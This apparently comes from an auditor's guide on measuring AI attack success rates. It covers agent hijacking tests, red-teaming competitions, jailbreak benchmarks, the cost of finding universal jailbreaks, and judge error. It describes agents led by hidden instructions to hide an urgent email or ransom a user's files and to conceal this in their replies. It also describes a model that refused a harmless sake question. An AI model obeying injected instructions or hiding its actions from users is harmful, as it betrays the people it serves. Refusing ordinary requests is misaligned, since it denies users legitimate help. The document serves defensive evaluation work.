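Attack success can be counted per attempt or per goal. In the first illustrative test of the bank's assistant, the rates were 3% per attempt and 24% per goal. A rate per goal is incomplete without the number of attempts, since more attempts can raise it but not lower it. The best-of-K success rate is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in K attempts, so it includes that number.

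As with repeated attempts to extract a passage of training data, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 2% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

The 87% holds only if every scenario has the same 2% rate. If the attack instead always succeeds in 2% of scenarios and never in the others, the success rate is 2% whether each scenario is attempted once or 100 times. The table adds a case between these two.

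| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half of the scenarios fail 4% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 2% of scenarios always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

These assistants would have the same headline rate but need different remedies. If a few scenarios always fail, the bank could find and fix them. If every scenario fails occasionally, there is no specific weakness to fix, and the bank would do better to limit how often a stranger can try or what the assistant can do without approval.

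Testers should therefore calculate the best-of-K rate for each goal and then average the results. Putting the overall average into the formula gives the highest figure that is possible for that average. If testers make n attempts at a goal and c of them succeed, they can also estimate the rate for a smaller number K, by asking what share of all possible sets of K attempts would have contained a success:

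1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. One success in 50 attempts gives a best-of-10 rate of 20% for that goal. These formulas don't account for an attacker who learns from each failure and writes a better email next time.

### The 2025 hijacking tests

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early demonstration of both effects, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task for its user and encounters material with hidden instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

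The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on another, so the increase did not come from fitting an attack to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated environments, which they were not designed for.

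In a further experiment, the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once for five malicious goals. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, 25 attempts would have brought the average to almost 100%, so nearly every attempt must have failed in some scenarios.

The five goals also differed greatly in harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to copy the user's largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The second succeeded much less often, but CAISI argues that this is no reason to ignore it and recommends reporting each goal separately.

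### The 2026 competition

These tests covered one model, which developers have long since replaced. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models through a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition with several developers and the UK and US government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

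Each participant controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or part of a web page. The attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action, and in nearly all scenarios the agent's final reply to its user also had to show no sign of the attack. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The hospital group worries that the same could happen with messages from patients.

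Participants broke every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. If these had been spread evenly across the scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios instead of 13, so the model's weaknesses were probably concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

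The success rate here also depends on the denominator. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted about 67,600 attempts. The overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure.

The measured rate is also lower when an attack must stay concealed to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply passed the concealment check in only about half of those. Concealment matters a great deal for the hospital group, because staff who learn that the assistant skipped a message can still read it. For a payment that leaves the bank within seconds, the 16% is closer to the relevant figure. An auditor should ask for both the rate of harmful actions and the rate of concealed ones.

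Participants in the competition saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. However, successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so participants did not seem to be running out of working attacks, and a criminal after a large payment might persist for longer. The bank's scope statement allows its attacker 500 emails. If each email had a constant 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 92%.

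After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Of the attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same asymmetry, with attacks transferring from robust models to weaker ones but rarely the other way.

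A bank that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones may measure an attack success rate near zero and learn little. Attacks like those that broke the strongest model are the most useful to reuse, although the sample contained only 44 of them.

The models' general ability poorly predicted their resistance to attacks. The correlation between their scores on a hard science test and their attack success rates was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for Kimi K2.

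### Figures for newer models

Newer models resist these attacks better, though by how much depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, gives two sets of results for hidden instructions. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%. The other test used 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged across scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

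Repetition explains only part of the difference. A constant failure rate of 0.21% gives a 3% chance of at least one failure over 15 attempts, and an uneven rate with the same average could not give a higher one. The rest must come from differences between the tests. OpenAI's internal tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so Astra had already been trained against similar attacks. The Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to how the model handles email from strangers. It is not comparable with the 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the earlier competition, which was a rate per attempt against different attacks.

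Direct attacks, in which the user types the overriding instructions, are now much easier to resist than indirect attacks, in which the instructions are hidden. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, but cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a real breach. If a supplier shows the bank only the lower number, the bank should ask which kind of attack it covers.

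OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. The jailbreak tests in the system card measure the model without the classifiers that screen requests in the finished product. They are useful for comparing models, but an auditor who wants to know what a customer could get out of the product has to test it with the classifiers on.

More developers now seem to be reporting results for repeated attempts. In an earlier comparison of three developers, VentureBeat found that only one had published success rates by number of attempts, from 1 to 200. The Astra card includes results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

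### Fixed and adapting attacks

A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun, and results from different dates are directly comparable. But developers can train against attacks they know, and the set then measures little except whether they did. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models score too well on them. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attackers easily broke defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

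An adaptive attacker, either a person or another model, uses each failure to revise the attack. This is closer to what a criminal would do, but the test result depends on the attacker's skill and persistence.

The bank can run the fixed set after every update, to check that old weaknesses have not returned, and pay for an adaptive test before it approves a major new version. Keeping some attacks away from the developer also helps. In its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

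### Single messages and conversations

Some testers send a model one message and judge the reply. Others let the attacker continue the conversation, rephrase requests and build on partial answers. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared the two approaches in May on 15 commercial models, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 longer attacks in total. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and therefore has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

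| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally resistant to single-turn attacks, but multi-turn attacks worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Across all 15 models, single-turn attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. When the testers switched on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on it fell by about 45 percentage points.

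All three of Amazon's Nova models instead did better against the longer attacks, and the attacks' success rate against Nova Lite was almost 35 points lower. An attacker with several turns should do at least as well as an attacker with one, because they can always stop after the first. The two tests therefore probably used different attacks, in which case the gaps for the other models also mix the effect of extra turns with the effect of different attacks. Conley and Chang tested the models without the instructions and filters of a finished product, and they call the study a snapshot. Its safest conclusion is that a single-turn score doesn't predict a multi-turn one.

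Whether the bank needs multi-turn tests depends on how an attacker reaches its assistant. An attacker who emails the assistant and receives replies can adjust the next email, so the bank should test whole exchanges. Instructions hidden in a document that the assistant reads once have one chance to work, although the attacker may be able to send more documents.

One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests combines multi-turn conversations with repeated attempts. An automated attacker converses with the model and revises its approach as it goes. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The pass rate is therefore 100% minus the attacker's best-of-n success rate. A curve of pass rates for different values of n is more useful to an auditor than a single rate, because the auditor can read off the rate for the number of attempts expected from the attacker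 named in the audit's scope.

### False refusals

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore also measure the false refusal rate:

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

As an illustration, the hospital group compares two filter settings on 200 hostile messages and 2,000 genuine ones. The looser setting lets through 4 hostile messages (an attack success rate of 2%) and blocks 20 genuine ones (a false refusal rate of 1%). The stricter setting lets through 1 hostile message (0.5%) and blocks 160 genuine ones (8%). The stricter setting may be worth the extra work if the blocked messages go to a nurse within the hour, but if they wait until the next day, one of the 160 may be from a patient who needs help sooner.

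The genuine messages in the test have to include difficult ones. A patient who asks how many painkillers are dangerous may have just taken too many, but the question resembles those a filter is meant to stop. A test with only appointment requests would show a false refusal rate near zero for almost any filter.

Developers report how often models fail to refuse harmful requests and how often they refuse legitimate ones, and one rate often rises as the other falls. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding and cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since OpenAI reports that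 Astra improved on its predecessors in both respects.

For an agent, the equivalent measure is whether it still finishes the user's task when attacked. If the bank's assistant stops working whenever it detects hidden instructions in an email, a fraudster can't use them to steal money but can still block the queue.

### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

Most of the tests so far use their own attacks and rules. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has tried to create a common measure for jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define it as follows:

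Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attacks − safe-response rate under attack

The testers first send a model 1,200 prompts that ask for harmful content in 12 categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. An automated judge labels each response as violating or not. A program then turns every prompt into several jailbreak attempts, one for each attack tactic, and the same judge labels the new responses. Because the original prompts and the judge are the same in both rounds, the difference in results comes mainly from the attacks.

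Across 39 text models, the safe-response rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack, and 35 of the models received a lower grade. In a test of five models that also accept images, the rate fell from 83.25% to 57.98%. All the models had published weights, and MLCommons has kept their names secret, so a buyer can't use the results to choose between products.

The gap can mislead on its own, because a model that often gives harmful answers without any attack has less room to get worse. In the benchmark's results, sexual content had by far the smallest gap of the 12 categories, at 6.41 points, but also the lowest safe-response rate under attack, at 52.87%. An organisation that set a maximum acceptable gap would have rated the worst category as the best. Goel and colleagues report all three numbers, and auditors should insist on seeing them.

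The average over tactics can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer without an attack, and testers try 20 tactics, of which only one works, but it works on every prompt. The gap is only 5 points, yet anyone who knows that tactic can get a harmful answer to every prompt. In the actual results, some tactics worked much better than others, and the weaker ones pulled the average down. Because the testers record the result of each tactic on each prompt, they could also calculate the share of prompts on which at least one tactic worked, which is the success rate of an attacker with time to try them all.

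Goel and colleagues state that the jailbreak benchmark does not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. It covers single exchanges in English, and its attacks come from public sources, so it doesn't measure resistance to new ones. MLCommons considers the judge's error rates too high for important decisions. It planned to release a full version in the first quarter of 2026 but still lists the benchmark as a draft, version 0.5.

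The larger limitation for the bank and the hospital group is that the benchmark only tests what a model will write for a user who asks for something harmful, not whether a stranger's email can make an assistant prepare a payment or open a patient's record. A small Resilience Gap may be a reason to shortlist a model, but each organisation still has to run hijacking tests on its own assistant, with its own tools and permissions.

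## Measuring how much effort an attack takes

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed, but not how much effort they take. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that receive the same harmful request. One complies on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth, but a test that allows ten attempts gives both a success rate of 100%. A low rate can also mislead, because an attack that works only 0.5% of the time costs $2 per success on average if each attempt costs one cent.

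*TRACE* (2026) gives the simplest measure of effort:

cost per success = average spend per goal ÷ share of goals reached

If testers use an average of 40 queries per goal and reach 20% of their goals, they need 200 queries per success. If an undefended version of the same model takes 10 queries per success, the defences have increased the queries needed by a factor of 20.

The cost of an attack has to include the failed attempts. Anthropic once ran Mythos Preview a thousand times to search for software flaws, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the best-known flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Neither figure is a fair price for one flaw, because the $50 leaves out the failed runs and the $20,000 covers every finding. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) estimates the cost at no more than $417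 to $833 per finding, assuming 24 to 48 findings.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI published prices of this kind for universal jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models with 1,500 candidate attacks. They assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 candidates, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

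The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in a domain. Testing every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the testers first tried each candidate on 8 requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of these went on to all 72.

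| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-built candidates | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The attacker's skill mattered more than the choice between the two weaker models. Random candidates were 3.5 times as likely to work on Grok as on Gemini, but on Gemini, expert-built candidates were 26 times as likely to work as random ones. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates worked, so an attacker with similar experience could expect to succeed on the first or second try.

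The domain also mattered. In the random search, no candidate was universal for biological weapons on any of the four models, including Grok. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, attributes this partly to developers having started their safeguards with biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result by describing $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that works across every domain, when $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

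FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must withstand these known attacks and easily found variations on them, so that none can reliably obtain usable help with such weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet the standard with defences that others have already described publicly and used, so it is hard to argue that the requirement is unreasonable. An auditor has better grounds to fail a model for not meeting the standard than to pass one for meeting it, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues state that meeting the standard does not guarantee security.

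The leaderboard doesn't measure false refusals. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all the harmful requests before the model answered, even without a jailbreak. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model.

### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost an attacker to find one universal jailbreak and stop. The attacker picks candidates at random, screens each one on 8 requests, and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Survivors go through a longer confirmation of 103 queries, including the first 8. That number is large enough to distinguish, with conventional limits on statistical error, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The estimate multiplies four factors:

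expected cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per usable jailbreak × redundancy factor

The values below are illustrative.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Price per query | $0.05 |
| Queries per candidate, if 5% pass the screening | 8 + 0.05 × (103 − 8) = 12.75 |
| Candidates per usable jailbreak | 100 |
| Redundancy factor | 2 |
| Expected cost | $127.50 |

Without screening, every candidate needs all 103 queries and the cost rises to $1,030. FAR.AI estimates that screening lowers the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Gemini from about $6,200 to $581.

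If the supplier doubles its price per query, the model becomes twice as expensive to break and looks more secure, although its safeguards are the same. An auditor should therefore also report the number of queries, which is 2,550 in this example.

The redundancy factor is the most debatable of the four. It is 1 when the successful candidates are all different and rises as they become more alike. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations on one idea amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones. But an attacker who draws at random from a fixed pool needs the same number of draws, on average, whether or not the ten working candidates resemble each other. The factor makes more sense as a rough allowance for attackers who don't have FAR.AI's pool. The illustrative cost is about $64 without the factor, and auditors should ask for the figures with and without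 it.

The formula also leaves out the attacker's labour, the cost of building the tools, and any accounts the developer closes. Gleave thinks account bans are currently weak because resellers make them cheap to get around, and suggests requiring a minimum deposit. Suppose a developer requires a $50 deposit per account and closes each account after 100 suspicious queries, keeping the balance. The attacker would then need 26 accounts to make the 2,550 queries, at a total cost of $1,300, even though the model is no harder to jailbreak.

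### Why one model has two prices

The headline price of $58 for Grok is the total spent on the random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,650. The formula gives higher prices: $102 to $206 for Grok in the four domains where it failed, and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the same domains. Timm and colleagues prefer the formula because a real attacker may need only one jailbreak.

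The formula gives higher prices because it requires a longer confirmation, discounts candidates that only just work, and adds the redundancy factor. It also prices each domain separately, while the $58 covers a success in any of them. Stopping at the first success does not explain the difference. If 63 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker will find the first after about 16 candidates on average, which at $3.65 per candidate again comes to $58.

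Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank Grok's four domains differently. Cyber is the cheapest to attack by average spending, at $24, and the most expensive by the formula, at $206. A developer deciding which safeguard to fix first would therefore start with cyber based on average spending, but leave it until last based on the formula.

The dollar amounts also depend heavily on the assumed attacker. The median cost of breaking Gemini across the five domains is $285 with three screening queries per candidate and about $3,300 with none. Grok remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, in every variation that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

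### What "more than $14,200" means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues report a cost of "more than $14,200" in every domain. When testers find no jailbreak, they cannot divide by the number found, so they use a statistical limit called the rule of three. If 0.3% of all possible candidates worked, 1,000 random ones would all fail only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%, and that an attacker would need at least 333 candidates on average. Leaving out the redundancy factor,

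lower bound = price per query × queries per candidate × (candidates tried ÷ 3)

At $0.05 a query and 103 queries per candidate, the bound is about $1,700. It doubles if the testers try 2,000 candidates, and doubles again if the supplier charges twice as much, but neither change makes the model safer. If the attacker spends only the 8 screening queries on each candidate, the bound falls to $133, slightly more than the $128 it cost to break the model using known weaknesses.

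A bound of $14,200 from 1,000 candidates with full confirmation implies a price of about 41 cents per query. But the same $14,200 appears in every domain where the testers found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, both with and without screening. Separate estimates would normally differ, because models differ in price and screening reduces the number of queries. The figure therefore looks like a common ceiling, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is more secure than Sol, or whether Grok's biology safeguards are as strong as theirs.

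The figure is a limit on the average effort an attack takes, although Timm and colleagues describe it as a minimum for every attacker. If 0.3% of candidates work, an attacker who puts in a tenth of the average effort still has about a 10% chance of success. The limit also applies only to random draws from FAR.AI's pool. Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break the strongest models in weeks.

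These prices date from July, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models since. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of them, but it reports the chance of a break within one attempt. In November, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't be converted into a price for a universal jailbreak, because they don't show how much a query costs or whether one attack would work on many requests.

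### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from the first model and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to get it from the second. The two attacks worked about equally well once found, so their success rates would not have shown the improvement.

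Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric". One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies also reports that the experts have developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences got better, so an hour of their work in 2026 may achieve more than an hour did in 2024.

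Later results concern cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and could not verify how well OpenAI's final fix worked. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety report, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are compatible, because UK AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, and OpenAI addressed the attacks they reported before it released GPT-5.6. But the results show that a high price for random search is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would spend. At an illustrative $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200, less than a tenth of $14,200.

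An outsider would probably need longer than UK AISI. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the safety monitors' reasoning. Auditors who report expert hours should also report what the experts could see and which attacks they already knew.

The effort a developer puts into testing is different from the effort an attack takes. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours (measured in equivalents of NVIDIA's older A100 chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This is evidence of a serious search, but an auditor needs to know what the search found and how much longer it took to find a jailbreak after each fix.

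Measures of effort have to include unsuccessful testers as well. Suppose the bank gives five testers 40 hours each to make its assistant prepare an unauthorised payment. Three succeed, after 3, 9 and 22 hours, and two run out of time. The successful testers took about 11 hours on average, but the whole team worked 114 hours, or 38 per success. The median is 22 hours, however long the last two would have taken. A report that gives only the 11 hours makes the assistant look easier to break than it was.

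### Counting computation

Automated attacks take little human time, so Ehghaghi and colleagues measured them by the number of arithmetic operations they require. Cryptographers have long used a similar measure, the "work factor", which is the computing effort needed to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack, with up to ten queries per request, on ten open models of at most about 8 billion parameters. For each attack on each model, they plotted the share of harmful requests that succeeded against the average computation used, then found the amount of computation at which half had succeeded.

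On one model without safety training, all three attacks eventually succeeded on every request, so the success rates alone do not show how much the attacks differed in effort. The most efficient attack needed 9.2 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, and the least efficient needed 59.3 trillion.

Safety training had mixed effects. In a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the success rate of the attack that used the least computation fell only from 86% to 83%, while the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests rose by about 16%. But the success rate of the attack that used the most computation rose from 36% to 67%. Most attackers would choose the attack that uses the least computation, and the training helped slightly against it. Protection also varied by topic, as that attack needed about five times as much computation for requests about harassment as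 for requests about cybercrime.

Computation is a poor measure of attack effort when the target models differ in size. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the most computationally intensive attack needed 20 times as much computation on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on one with half a billion. Most of that increase comes from model size, since the attack runs the target model repeatedly and the larger model is about 15 times the size. If a company hosts the model, the company does that computing and the attacker sees only what the company charges for it.

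The attacks also needed little computing time. The most compute-intensive one took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or roughly one to three minutes per request. These figures are useful for comparing attacks, but so little computing time would not deter an attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, or attacks designed to get around a particular defence.

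### The cost of copying an attack

Once a jailbreak is public, all these measures can greatly overstate the effort that later attackers need, as can an attack potential score for the first attacker. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, the search cost averages $14.20 per user.

UK AISI's comparison mixes two kinds of effort. The 10-minute attack was already public, so that figure is close to the time needed to copy an attack, while the 7-hour figure is the time needed to invent one. The second model was clearly better defended, because its testers had to find a new attack. But later attackers may not need 40 times as long to break it, because once its jailbreak is public, copying it may also take minutes.

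The effort needed for the first break still matters, because it affects how soon a break happens and how many people can achieve it. A jailbreak that takes a lot of effort to find may also stay private. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the strongest models to zero-days, software flaws that are valuable because the maker doesn't yet know about them. A secret jailbreak reaches fewer attackers than a published one, but it may keep working for longer because the developer has no report to act on.

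Reporting a jailbreak doesn't guarantee a prompt fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes developers that dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. Downloaded copies of a model with published weights stay vulnerable even if the developer acts, and FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break such a model.

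An attack copied to a different model is less certain to work. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on a half-billion-parameter model and tried them on a different 8-billion-parameter model. The attacks worked on 15% of requests, and further preparation on the small model hardly improved the result.

Which measure of effort matters most depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for help with a weapon can use any sufficiently capable model, so the relevant measure is the effort needed to break the easiest one. Strong safeguards on Claude or GPT do not make Grok harder to break. A fraudster who wants a bank's money has to get past that bank's own assistant. The bank should therefore time how long its testers take to trigger an unauthorised payment, then give the email that worked to a colleague with no security training and time how long they take to repeat the attack. It should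 report both times, for example 30 hours for the first attack and 20 minutes for the repeat.

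## Checking that a measured success rate is valid

Testers can calculate an attack success rate correctly and still mislead the people who rely on it. They may have counted differently from the team whose results they compare with their own, used test prompts that aren't harmful, or relied on a judge that makes mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines these problems using jailbreak studies and argues that published success rates often don't support the claim that one system is safer than another, or that one attack works better.

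### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate, like a survival rate in a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive, compared with 40% on the old one. The claim that the new drug is better is about future patients, and the trial doesn't support it if the researchers counted survivors after two years in one group and three years in the other, no matter how many patients they enrolled.

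They set two conditions for comparing success rates. "Conceptual coherence" means that the quantities the two rates estimate are worth comparing. "Measurement validity" means that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to estimate. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it does not protect against a failure of either condition.

To define the success rate they want to measure, testers need a threat model with three parts. The success criterion specifies which responses count as a success. The distribution of goals specifies what attackers might ask for and how often. The conditions cover the attacker's access, information and resources, such as whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target model or has to develop it on a different one. Testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one result.

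Studies use different criteria for success. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak only if the response gave specific, actionable help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even if the malicious code it wrote would not run. The success rate can also depend on the mix of goals tested, which is easy to overlook. The bank's scope statement names unauthorised payments as a goal, but testers who mostly try $50 refunds may get a very different rate from testers who mostly try $50,000 transfers.

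### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. After 500 search steps, the testers generated one response per request, and the attack succeeded on 31% of requests. The other attack, Generation Exploitation, keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples words. For each request, the testers generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. This attack succeeded on 89% of requests, and the testers concluded that it was more effective than GCG.

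The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. A fairer test would take 392 of the 500 strings that GCG tried and count a success if any of them worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures spread the successes over more requests, so more requests succeeded at least once in 49 attempts even when the single-response rate barely changed.

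The same problem can make an elaborate attack look better than it is. An evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods gave each method about 50 attempts per request but the undisguised requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that evaluation, undisguised requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the undisguised requests 50 attempts at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not exactly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model.

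They recommend plain resampling as a baseline for any attack that gets several attempts. The bank's testers could send an undisguised instruction to pay a stranger, repeating it as many times as they send each disguised one. If both work equally often, the disguise doesn't help the attack, and a filter that looks for disguised instructions won't solve the problem.

### Test prompts that break no rule

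The evaluation of 17 jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful prompts in 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. One prompt in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, been borderline for seven, and been clearly acceptable for two. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden but didn't include enough detail for the model to do it. The evaluation had reported a success rate above 80% in the political category as a sign that OpenAI's ban was failing.

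A high success rate without any attack may mean that the test is counting harmless answers as harmful. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the plain prompts "succeeded". An auditor should read the prompts before concluding that a model is unsafe. The bank could make the same mistake by counting it as a breach when its assistant tells customers their own balances.

Comparisons between categories need particular care because nobody has checked that the prompts are equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. If the prompts match what real users ask, a difference between categories at least shows where the system misbehaves more often in practice.

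### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Suppose the true success rate is *a*. The judge recognises some share of the real successes, its true-positive rate (TPR), and wrongly counts some share of the failed attacks as successes, its false-positive rate (FPR). Real successes make up *a* of all attacks and failures make up 1 − *a*, so on average the testers will report

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

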